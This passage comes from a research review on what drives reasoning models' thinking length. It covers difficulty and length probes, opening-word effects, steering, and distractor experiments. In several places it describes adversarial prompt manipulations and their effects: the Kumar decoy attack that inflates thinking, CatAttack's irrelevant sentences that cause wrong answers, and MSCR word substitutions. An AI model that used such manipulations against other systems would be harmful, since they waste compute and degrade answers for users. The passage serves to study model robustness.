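Sheng and colleagues also used the length probe outside mathematics. They took 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chat assistants, and made a second version of each using an attack that Kumar and colleagues published in 2025. The attack adds decoy material to a prompt so that a reasoning model thinks longer but still answers the original question correctly. The probe predicted significantly longer thinking for the versions with decoys. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a provider could use such predictions to spot overthinking before it starts and send the question to a cheaper model.

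A decoy can add real work, so a higher prediction for the same user question doesn't prove that surface cues drive the estimate. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and also contains a Sudoku. If the model tries to solve the Sudoku, it will need thousands of tokens, so a prediction of long thinking is correct even though the user gets nothing from the extra work.

The decoy also makes the prompt longer and may add numbers, rules and technical words. A probe that responded only to these features would also predict longer thinking. Decoys of equal length could help separate the two explanations. One might contain an unsolved puzzle and another the same puzzle followed by its solution. The vocabulary would be similar, but the solved version would leave little work to do. Sheng and colleagues compared only plain questions with attacked ones.

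Probes can also behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of text. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in an answer, then tested them on other datasets. Probes trained on natural-language questions did better than guessing the new dataset's median in only 29 of 44 such tests. A padded AlpacaEval question is very unlike a MATH problem, so some of the rise in predicted length could be probe error that doesn't reflect the model's own processing.

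### The first word of the thinking

The first word a model writes can also substantially change how long it thinks. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that on MATH-500, the shortest responses of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began with "To" or "First" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". The difference in length could come from the questions instead, if the model tends to open easy ones with "To".

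*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models begin their thinking on the same questions with each of the four words. The difference in length remained. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the 7B model averaged 283 tokens after "First" and 926 after "Okay". On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it averaged 1,622 and 2,797. The prompt and the hidden state before thinking were identical in each pair, so a length probe would predict the same length for both. Whatever estimate that state contains therefore does not fix how long the model thinks.

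The first word of a model's reasoning can change how long it thinks even when the text right after that word stays the same. To test whether the opening works only through the text it leads to, Liu and colleagues took existing reasoning, replaced its first word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the 7B model wrote another 1,019 tokens after an "Okay" or "Alright" opening, but only 347 when "First" replaced that word. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 94.5% against 94.8%. On MATH-500, replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 240 to 1,104 tokens. The effect was weaker on HumanEval, where changing to a short opening removed only 5% to 13% of the remaining thinking across the three models.

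The first word keeps its influence because the model still uses it at later steps through attention, the mechanism for drawing on earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities under "First" and "Okay" at each position. On the two mathematics datasets, the 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When the researchers blocked attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in reasoning length between the two openings shrank by 51% to 96%. All three models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so these particular words may matter less in models trained differently.

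Length predictions also change as the text grows. For most combinations of model and dataset, Merzouk and colleagues predicted the remaining length better from the current hidden state than by counting down from the estimate at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length jumped by about 73 tokens on average when the word "Wait" appeared, though they acknowledge that the probe may simply have learned a large weight for that word. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) similarly warns that probes that estimate how far reasoning has progressed may partly track token position and expected length.

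The effect of the first word is compatible with an accurate length probe and might explain some of its accuracy. Suppose two questions need the same work, and on both a model writes 900 tokens after opening with "Okay" and 300 after opening with "To". If it opens with "Okay" 90% of the time on one question and 10% on the other, its average lengths will be 840 and 360 tokens. A probe could predict this difference from the likely opening alone. That information is probably available to the probe, because it uses the hidden state right before thinking begins and predicts best from the later layers, which are closest to the model's choice of the next token.

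Sheng and colleagues' steering results fit this possibility. Subtracting their vector at λ = −0.2 lowered the score for "Alright" by 0.20, while the scores for "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait" moved by less than 0.0002. In one example, the 32B model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100. It normally opened with "Okay" and wrote 2,253 tokens, but after subtraction it opened with "First" and finished within a paragraph. Testing a length probe only on attempts with the same forced opening would show how much it predicts beyond the first word. Liu and colleagues found that the natural mix of openings varied between datasets, but those datasets differ in difficulty, wording and format, so this doesn't show which of these differences makes a model begin with "Okay".

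## What difficulty probes read, after controls for surface features

A difficulty probe can score well by reading true difficulty from the hidden states, or by picking up prompt length, vocabulary or topic. Several studies have measured how much of a probe's accuracy remains after controlling for these surface features.

### Why surface features predict difficulty

Longer mathematics problems tend to be harder for language models, but the link is weak. Cabrera and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.28 between word count and failure, which corresponds to only about 8% of the variation in ranks. They also fitted a regression that gave each of their five models its own baseline and sensitivity to length. On average, doubling the length of the problem statement was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the failure rate.

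Short problems can also be hard. In one sample problem, the task is to find every whole number m from 1 to 30 for which no rectangle with whole-number sides u and v has both an area of m¹⁹ and a value of v − 3u divisible by 14. The problem statement is about 60 words long, but the written solution involves remainders, parity and several separate cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that solution length reflects mathematical complexity more directly than prompt length does, although it also depends on how the solution's author writes.

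Longer statements often describe more work, which is probably the main reason length predicts difficulty. Cui and colleagues found that GSM8K questions in which intermediate results feed into later calculations were about 1.5 units harder on the Rasch scale than other questions. An increase of that size lowers a test-taker's chance of success from 50% to about 18%. Questions that require working out a rate, ratio or percentage were about 2 units harder. In logic puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, having to order five or more things added about 1.4 units.

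To test whether these properties cause difficulty, the researchers had a language model edit questions to add or remove one property at a time. Edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%. On the logic puzzles, edits meant to increase difficulty lowered accuracy from 61% to 37%, and edits meant to reduce it raised accuracy from 37% to 65%.

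The edits changed difficulty, but some also changed prompt length. One made a shopping problem harder by adding a fourth kind of clothing and its price. Another made a problem about four dogs easier by removing a dog and the sentence about how far it walks. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the original question would show how much of the effect comes from the extra words. The results support the view that demands on the solver drive difficulty, but without that comparison they don't rule out a contribution from length.

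### Human-rated and model-derived difficulty

The highest accuracies for difficulty probes come from a survey of 60 models by Lugoloobi and Russell. They sampled 500 questions from each mathematics dataset, trained separate probes at every layer and at each token position after the question, and tested each probe on held-out questions. The best rank correlations were 0.88 for the AMC competition problems, 0.81 for Codeforces programming problems and 0.58 for the GSM8K word problems. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best result from many layers and positions.

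Much of the AMC result may come from vocabulary. The best probe explains 78% of the variation (the squared correlation), against about 53% for the word-based regression of Lugoloobi and colleagues. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the hidden states carry some information about difficulty beyond vocabulary, though much less than the correlation of 0.88 seems to show.

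The results for small models suggest the same thing. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a coding model with half a billion parameters, predicted AMC difficulty at 0.84, almost as well as those of models more than a hundred times larger. A model that small can probably solve few competition problems, so its hidden states are more likely to reflect a question's topic and wording than the work its solution requires. On Codeforces programming problems, however, the same model reached only 0.57, against 0.81 for the best large model, so predicting their difficulty seems to take a more capable model.

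Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each model's best correlation and a perfect score of 1:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α),

where ρ is the correlation, N is the number of parameters, and C and α are fitted constants. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. A tenfold increase in size therefore closes about 10% of the gap on AMC, 14% on Codeforces and less than 5% on GSM8K.

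Because only the GSM8K scores come from language models, the researchers conclude that models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. But GSM8K also differs from the other datasets in containing only grade-school word problems, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to lower correlations. Some of its reference answers are also wrong, which makes some easy questions look very hard. A fairer comparison would use difficulty scores from both people and models for the same questions.

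Other results suggest that the problem lies partly with GSM8K. Cui and colleagues trained a probe on the last-token hidden states of Gemma-3-4B to predict model-derived difficulty. It explained 19% of the variation in that difficulty on GSM8K but 55% on the logic puzzles, which implies a correlation of at least 0.74. The puzzles are an easy case for a probe, though, because some come in versions with three, five or seven objects, and the number is obvious from the prompt.

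Lugoloobi and Russell found a similar contrast while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to MATH problems. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for AMC difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while probes for GSM8K difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. They suggest that training strengthens a stable human signal and overwrites a noisy model-derived one. The contrast could also arise because the training problems were competition problems, which resemble AMC questions much more than GSM8K ones. The main comparison also follows a single training run of one small model.

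### Removing topic and prompt length

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* uses a stricter test, partial correlation, to remove the effects of prompt length, topic and first-token entropy together. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and is zero when one token is certain. The test uses DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems with human difficulty labels. The table shows rank correlations with human-rated difficulty.

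| Model | Probe alone | Probe after all three controls | First-token entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The study emphasizes that all three correlations stay positive after the controls, which suggests that the probe measures more than the model's uncertainty. But the correlations drop a lot, especially for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, retains the most correlation.

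Entropy can't explain most of the drop. The study also reports the correlation between entropy and difficulty with the probe held fixed, from which we can calculate the effect of controlling for entropy alone. If all the figures come from the same questions, that control would lower the probe's correlations only to about 0.79, 0.84 and 0.82. Topic and prompt length must account for most of the rest.

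The accuracy lost after these controls may still reflect real difficulty, because advanced topics need more knowledge and topic can therefore be a cause of difficulty. Suppose every topology problem in a collection is hard and every arithmetic problem is easy. A probe that detected only the topic would predict difficulty perfectly, but its partial correlation with difficulty after controlling for topic would be zero. The probe would be using a real feature of the problem, but it couldn't distinguish a hard topology problem from an easy one.

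The control can also remove too little. Within a topic, harder problems may still use denser notation or rarer words, which a probe could detect. The remaining 0.43 for the reasoning model could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how much information about true difficulty its hidden states contain.

A probe tested on a different dataset can't rely on cues that predict difficulty only in its training data. The same study applied its DeepMath probes to MATH500 without retraining them. Their rank correlations with MATH's difficulty levels fell to 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.25 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When the correlations were calculated within each of MATH's seven subjects and averaged, they were almost the same, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.22. Subject therefore doesn't explain how the probes ranked these problems. This is the study's best evidence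 that they read something more specific than topic.

The reasoning model did best on DeepMath after the controls but worst on the new dataset. The researchers suggest that distillation compressed the differences between easy and hard problems in its hidden states. The model's average predicted difficulty rose only from 3.26 at MATH level 1 to 3.85 at level 5, compared with 2.33 to 4.56 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Human labels in both datasets may correlate with similar notation, so even successful transfer doesn't rule out every surface cue.

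### A baseline built from the prompt

Researchers can also fit the same kind of regression to surface features alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Gjølbye and colleagues built such a baseline from the number of characters, words, sentences and numerals in each prompt, and the share of its tokens that are distinct. These features explained about 4% of the variation in the study's Rasch difficulty scores on programming problems and 8% on mathematics problems.

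Probes on hidden states did much better, explaining 22% to 37% of the variation on programming problems across the six reasoning models at the best combination of layer and position during the reasoning. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH, the figure was about 30%. The researchers averaged hidden states over several runs of each problem and tested the probes on problems left out of training.

They also removed the part of both the hidden states and the difficulty scores that reasoning length predicts, because a probe might otherwise identify hard problems just by detecting that the model had written a lot. The probe still predicts some of the remaining difficulty, so the hidden states contain information about difficulty that reasoning length doesn't reflect, at least not linearly.

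However, the five descriptors are a weak baseline. Vocabulary predicted AMC difficulty far better than word count did, so a baseline that included vocabulary would probably explain more than 4% or 8% here too. The probes also had access to the model's own work. A hidden state halfway through the reasoning may reflect a failed approach or a long calculation that was not in the prompt.

The hidden state at the end of the prompt is more relevant to what sets thinking length in advance. Gjølbye and colleagues also trained probes there, and compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same or closely related base models. On programming problems, probes were about equally accurate for both groups. During generation on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, probes on the ordinary models were more accurate, explaining 36% to 50% of the variation, compared with 16% to 33% for the reasoning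 models. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make difficulty easier to read with a linear probe.

### Comparing attempts at one problem

Probes that predict whether an attempt will succeed can end up measuring difficulty, because attempts at easy problems usually succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) separates success from difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem.

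The usual accuracy measure for such probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A probe can have a high AUROC without any information about individual attempts. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. The probe gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard problem a score of 0.1. The 10 correct and 10 incorrect attempts make 100 pairs:

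- In 81 pairs, a correct attempt at the easy problem faces an incorrect attempt at the hard one, and the probe ranks them correctly.
- In one pair, a correct attempt at the hard problem faces an incorrect attempt at the easy one, and the probe ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem, so they tie and count as 9.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either problem, it is exactly 0.5. Bulut writes the general relation as

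AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18. If a study uses only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled figure contains no comparison between attempts at the same problem.

Bulut applied this to public data with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, and recovered the hidden states by running the recorded text through a compressed copy of the model. After four tokens of output, a probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that David reported in 2025 using one attempt per problem. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts to compare, the average AUROC within a problem was 0.496, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

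The pooled accuracy therefore came almost entirely from differences between problems. To test how well such differences alone predict correctness, Bulut scored each attempt by the pass rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem. This score reached an AUROC of 0.981 without using any hidden states. In a larger set of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 outputs, most problems had only one other attempt, but the same method still reached 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for probes on hidden states.

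This control rules out information about the individual attempt as the main source of the probe's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the probe detects difficulty or wording, because both stay the same when a model attempts the same problem again. A probe that detected only mathematical notation would also score 0.5 within each problem.

Bulut trained a second probe to find differences between attempts at the same problem. It was also at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. When Bulut fitted probes to individual problems, most of the signal came from three of the 22, all with few failures. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered almost without reasoning. Probes could detect these failures in the hidden states from the first tokens. Since the problem was the same each time,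 the probes may have been detecting whether the model had started to reason at all in those cases.

The pooled AUROC also fell quickly as the model wrote, from 0.849 after four tokens to 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 from 32 onward. Bulut interprets the early signal as a trace of the prompt that fades from the latest hidden state. Gjølbye and colleagues could still predict difficulty later in the reasoning, but they averaged hidden states over several runs, which removes much of the variation between attempts. Even after the information fades from the latest hidden state, the model can still draw on the question through attention.

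### What hidden states add to the question text

A more direct test is whether hidden states improve a prediction that already uses the question. Bulut ran this test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and fixed the analysis before looking at the test results. The baseline used the problem's MATH level, its topic, five statistics of its text and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the model's internal signals over the first 512 tokens, including entropy and changes in its hidden states.

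The baseline predicted whether an attempt would succeed with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the internal signals raised it to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was −0.054 to +0.167, so there was no clear benefit, but a moderate one couldn't be excluded. For a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding the signals lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78. The test set had only 17 problems, and summaries of hidden states may lose information that a full probe would keep.

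The baseline also included a human difficulty rating, so it wasn't limited to surface features. Bulut got a similar result without the rating, but that baseline still included topic, which can help predict true difficulty.

Cui and colleagues compared a hidden-state probe with models that predict difficulty from the text. One was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained further for this task. The table shows the share of variation in difficulty that each method explained on new questions.

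| Method | GSM8K | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma-3-4B's last-token state | 19% | 55% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the question text | 36% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no judgements from Cui and colleagues' explanations | 37% | 58% |

RoBERTa almost certainly can't solve most of these questions, yet it predicted their difficulty better than the probe did. A judging model also made yes-or-no judgements about each question, such as whether it required several dependent calculations. Combining these judgements with the probe doubled the share of difficulty explained on GSM8K, to about 38%. The probe therefore did not capture a lot of the information available in the question itself.

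Gemma's hidden states may contain the information despite the low score. The researchers trained only a linear regression on frozen hidden states, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, whereas they fine-tuned RoBERTa for the task. With only about 1,300 GSM8K questions, a linear probe could easily miss a pattern that a larger dataset would reveal.

In all of these comparisons, the harder questions usually also have harder-looking wording. A better test would train a probe on ordinary questions, then try it on easy sums in formal notation and hard problems in short, plain sentences. If the probe ranked the sums as harder, it would be relying on the wording. If it ranked the hard problems higher, notation and prompt length could not explain its predictions. Pass rates would confirm which questions were harder for the model.

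### Whether the model uses difficulty to set length

Even a probe that passed every control would show only that the model's hidden states contain information about difficulty, not that the model uses it to set thinking length. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B uses this information by shifting its hidden states along the probe's difficulty direction while it thought about programming problems. The shifts were up to three standard deviations towards "easy" or "hard".

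Thinking length stayed within about 5% at every setting. It averaged 39,490 tokens at the easiest setting, 39,279 with no shift and 39,942 at the hardest. Random directions and directions at right angles to the probe's had equally small effects. These averages exceed the 32,768-token limit described for the study's other runs, so the steering runs must have used different settings or counted tokens differently. A limit close to 40,000 tokens could have hidden an increase but not a large decrease.

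This seems to conflict with the steering results of Sheng and colleagues, whose vector changed the same model's thinking length up to eightfold. But that vector captured anything that usually changes from easy to hard problems, including features related to length. Gjølbye and colleagues removed thinking length from the data before fitting their probe, so their direction represents the part of difficulty that does not vary with length. This makes it less surprising that adding the direction left length unchanged. They also changed the hidden states at only one layer instead of every layer.

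Other interventions gave less consistent results. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* identifies attention heads (the parallel parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens) whose output differs between easy and hard problems. Strengthening the "hard" heads and weakening the "easy" ones made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 3% to 15% less on the easier problems. The same kind of change made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 267 tokens more. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this kind of change and its reverse both gave shorter outputs than changing other heads of similar activity. If these heads carried a difficulty signal that set length, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

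Lugoloobi and Russell found that steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate, while steering it towards "hard" made them longer. Without steering, the model sometimes repeated one word until it reached the output limit, and steering towards "easy" shortened those answers by preventing the repetition. It also made the model write more Python code. These effects may have little to do with how a reasoning model decides when it has thought enough.

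Removing the difficulty information would be a more direct test, and Gjølbye and colleagues showed that this is feasible. On programming problems, removing three directions in sequence reduced the share of difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%. They did this on hidden states they had already recorded, so it couldn't affect how long the model thought. Doing it while the model runs would also require removing the information from the question's tokens, since the model could otherwise recover it through attention.

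## Changing the wording while keeping the problem fixed

The most direct way to test whether wording affects thinking length is to give a model the same problem in different words. If the average length changes by more than chance would explain, the new wording must have caused the change.

New wording can change how much work a problem takes, so a change in thinking length doesn't necessarily mean the model has misjudged the problem. Suppose a question asks for the cost of three pens at $2 each, and a researcher adds that a notebook costs $5. The answer is still $6, but the solver now has to notice that the notebook doesn't matter. Using thirty extra tokens to do this is reasonable, but two thousand is too many. Irrelevant material like the notebook's price is called a distractor.

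### Long irrelevant text before a problem

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each problem. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers. In another condition, the problem came second in a chat, after an unrelated question. The table shows average thinking length, with accuracy in brackets.

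| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Second question in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 17,404 (67.0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 7,530 (71.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24,180 (73.8%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 19,831 (69.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 (82.8%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 21,693 (82.5%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) |

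All five models thought less after the Shakespeare, with reductions of 14% to 51%. The earlier chat question shortened thinking in four of them, but Kimi K2 wrote slightly more. The chat history had a larger effect on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Gemini's thinking fell from 12,927 to 3,334 tokens there, while its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

Any extra work created by the Shakespeare plays would make thinking longer, so it can't explain these results. When the researchers read Qwen3-32B's reasoning on another set of problems, they found only brief remarks dismissing the plays as irrelevant. The olympiad problems hadn't become easier either, since all five models were less accurate after the Shakespeare text. But the lower accuracy doesn't prove the problems became harder, because thinking less can also cause mistakes. A model's pass rate after rewording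 therefore depends on both how hard the new version is and how long the model thinks about it.

Adding irrelevant text to the prompt shortened thinking, and adding more shortened it further. On MATH-500, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text cut Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18%, and longer insertions cut it by about half. These results also count against the idea that longer prompts simply make models think longer.

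Mathematical text had the same effect as Shakespeare. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 15,465 tokens and GPT-OSS-120B 11,055, slightly fewer than with the plays. Adding a lot of mathematical notation to the prompt therefore didn't lengthen thinking. However, the problems were already full of mathematics, so if notation does cue long thinking, it may already have had its full effect. The same lemmas might have a different effect on how long a model thinks about an easy sum.

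### How irrelevant text shortens thinking

Most of the reduction in reasoning came after the model had stated a candidate answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B first stated one after 698 tokens with added text, compared with 797 without it, a drop of 12%. The reasoning after that point, which is mostly checking, fell by 36%.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the added text directly affects stopping. They removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare placed before the problem. The problem and the remaining reasoning were identical in each comparison. The model ended its thinking within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. The word "Wait" appeared in 11%, 10% and 5% of the continuations, respectively. If the chance of stopping were the same at every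 token, it would have risen from about 0.37% to 0.96% per token between no added text and 16,000 added tokens.

The model also rated its confidence higher when irrelevant text preceded the problem. The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning when it was finished or nearly finished and had the model rate its confidence in the solution so far. For reasoning written without added text, the model gave the highest rating 62% of the time when the problem stood alone and 90% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before it. The reasoning was the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference.

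The added Shakespeare may affect the model's initial estimate of length as well as the end of thinking. It comes before the problem, so it can change the hidden states that the model computes for the problem itself. The model draws on those states throughout its reasoning, so a lower initial estimate could make it stop sooner even in the last 64 tokens. Applying a length probe to the prompts with and without Shakespeare would help test this. If the predicted lengths fell as much as the actual lengths, the change would already be present before thinking began.

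A prompt that demanded maximum effort did little to prevent the shortening. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's thinking by about 14% with or without the Shakespeare, so the plays still cut it by 51%. Further training worked better. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text added. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text cut its average thinking on MATH-500 from 2,671 to 1,908 tokens. Afterwards, the same amount cut it only from 2,869 to 2,806, so a long prompt doesn't have to shorten thinking. The added text still lowered the retrained model's accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, even though the model thought for nearly as long.

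### Distractors inside the question

Irrelevant material can have the opposite effect when it sits inside the question. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses counting questions whose answer is always two. Each prompt names two items, such as an apple and an orange, then gives one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The distractors are either sentences with probabilities and other numbers or pieces of Python code.

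As the number of numerical distractors rose, models reasoned for longer and became less accurate. Longer responses were also less accurate than shorter ones to the same questions. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. Gema and colleagues argue that the core question is equally easy however many distractors surround it, so the models seem to be misled by how complicated the question looks.

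The distractors add some work, as in the AlpacaEval decoy test, because the solver has to decide whether each number matters, but that work should be small. If a model needed 40 tokens to dismiss each distractor, five distractors would justify about 200 extra tokens. To see how far the models exceed a reasonable amount, one could count how many reasoning sentences deal with distractors and how many of those repeat an earlier check.

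The content of the reasoning suggests that at least some of the excess is unnecessary. Gema and colleagues describe models that get distracted, consider the simple answer, then return to the distractors and answer incorrectly. They also found that models try to use all the information in the prompt, which is often sensible because most mathematics questions include only the numbers needed to solve them. Returning to the distractors after considering the right answer looks more like a failure to stop than a result of misjudging the difficulty. But the model may also have overestimated the difficulty from the start, which may have made the simple answer seem implausible.

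### Similarity, contradiction and length

The content of a distractor seems to matter more than its length. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to questions from 11 datasets covering reasoning, document search, tool use and other tasks. The distractors were random documents, random chat histories or texts that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The researchers measured how similar each distractor was to its question using sentence embeddings, which represent texts as vectors so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

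As similarity rose, models used more reasoning tokens and became less accurate. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer output, and the correlation was slightly negative. Lee and colleagues infer that models mistake similar distractors for useful information and spend tokens checking them.

The researchers sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by similarity, but the groups can also differ in their questions and kinds of distractor. The most similar group probably consists largely of the texts written to resemble the question, which may be more distracting for other reasons, such as containing plausible but useless claims. Testing each question with several distractors that vary in similarity would avoid this problem.

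Both this study and the Shakespeare experiment suggest that extra prompt length doesn't make models think longer. They seem to disagree about the effect of text that resembles the problem, because the olympiad lemmas were close to the problems in subject and still shortened thinking. This may be because the lemmas were labelled as old data and were unrelated to the specific quantities in the problem. A model has to check a distractor that could be part of the problem, but it can dismiss a labelled block of text in one sentence. To test this explanation, researchers could place the same sentences either inside the question or before it under such a label.

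Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, controlled the length of the added text more closely. They had a language model write helpful, irrelevant and misleading snippets for each of 6,828 school science questions, averaging 37, 35 and 34 tokens respectively. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B gave much longer responses after misleading snippets than after irrelevant ones, and the shortest after helpful ones. Prompt length can't explain this difference, and neither can the subject, because even the irrelevant snippets were about the topic of the question.

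But a misleading snippet changes the problem more than an irrelevant one does. One question asks which figure of speech appears in a remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant any more because it's too crowded. The answer is a paradox. The misleading snippet defines a paradox as a kind of exaggeration, so the model has to choose between that definition and its own knowledge, and it is reasonable to think longer about that. The misleading snippets also made the questions much harder. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 96% without a snippet, about 95% with an irrelevant one, and 77% to 80% with a misleading one. The study therefore shows that thinking length responds to what the added text means, which is different from responding to its surface.

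A distractor can also lower accuracy without making a model think longer. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested models that take both images and text. Adding objects, words or mathematical expressions to the image lowered accuracy but hardly changed the length of the reasoning. On visual mathematics problems, irrelevant sentences in the question text did lengthen the reasoning.

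Lower accuracy alone is therefore not enough to produce longer thinking. When the researchers counted the visual details that models mentioned in object-recognition tasks, the total stayed about the same as they added objects to the images, but more of the details described distractors. The models seem to have spent a similar amount of effort but directed more of it at the wrong objects. However, the image and text distractors also differed in content. On the mathematics problems, for example, the images contained handwritten expressions, while the prompts contained full sentences. Putting the same sentences in the images would show whether the difference in thinking length comes from where the text appears.

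### Short irrelevant sentences and swapped words

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, an automated search for irrelevant sentences that make models answer mathematics problems wrongly. One example is the remark that cats sleep most of their lives. The search runs on a cheaper model, and the researchers then try the sentences on stronger reasoning models. According to a Tildes forum post quoting the paper, responses at least doubled in length in 16% or more of cases, even when the answer was still correct.

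A sentence about cats adds almost no work to a mathematics problem, so a consistent doubling in length would be good evidence that length can change for reasons unrelated to the problem. But the 16% needs a baseline, because length also varies between runs of the same question. Suppose the natural logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.65 of the typical length. A second run would then be at least twice as long as the first about 16% of the time, even with the same prompt. The real variation may be smaller, in which case the added sentences had an effect. Comparing average lengths over many runs with and without them would show whether they did.

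The choice of sentences also limits how far the result applies to ordinary wording. CatAttack keeps sentences because they cause errors, so they are unlikely to be typical irrelevant remarks. A neutral sentence of the same length would be a useful control.

*MSCR* (2025) replaces words in the question with substitutes. On GSM8K and MATH500, models gave longer responses to most of the altered questions, and for some models the average length roughly doubled. Individual responses were sometimes four to ten times as long as the original, and more than ten times as long in some reasoning models. Response length hardly changed for the Gemma 2 models, which aren't reasoning models.

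Swapping a word can change a question's meaning or make it read strangely. Replacing "apples" with "pears" throughout leaves the problem the same, but if "every one" replaces "each" in the wrong place, the model may need to work out what the sentence means. Since the method selects for substitutions that expose weaknesses in mathematical reasoning, many of the successful ones are likely to be oddly worded. People could rate whether each altered question still has one clear reading, and the comparison could use only those that do.

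### Framing an easy question as a famous puzzle

Gema and colleagues also tested whether familiar framing can make a model misjudge a problem. They suspected that models had learned in training to associate certain phrases, such as statements about probability, with complex solutions. To test this, they wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, a room holds *n* people, with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to give the number of rooms, which is one.

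The models often began by noting that the question resembled the Birthday Paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's complex solution. Adding distractors tended to improve accuracy when the researchers set a reasoning budget in the prompt, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the distractors made the paradox harder to recognize, so the model paid more attention to the actual question. Added work does not easily explain this improvement, because more text to check should make a question harder.

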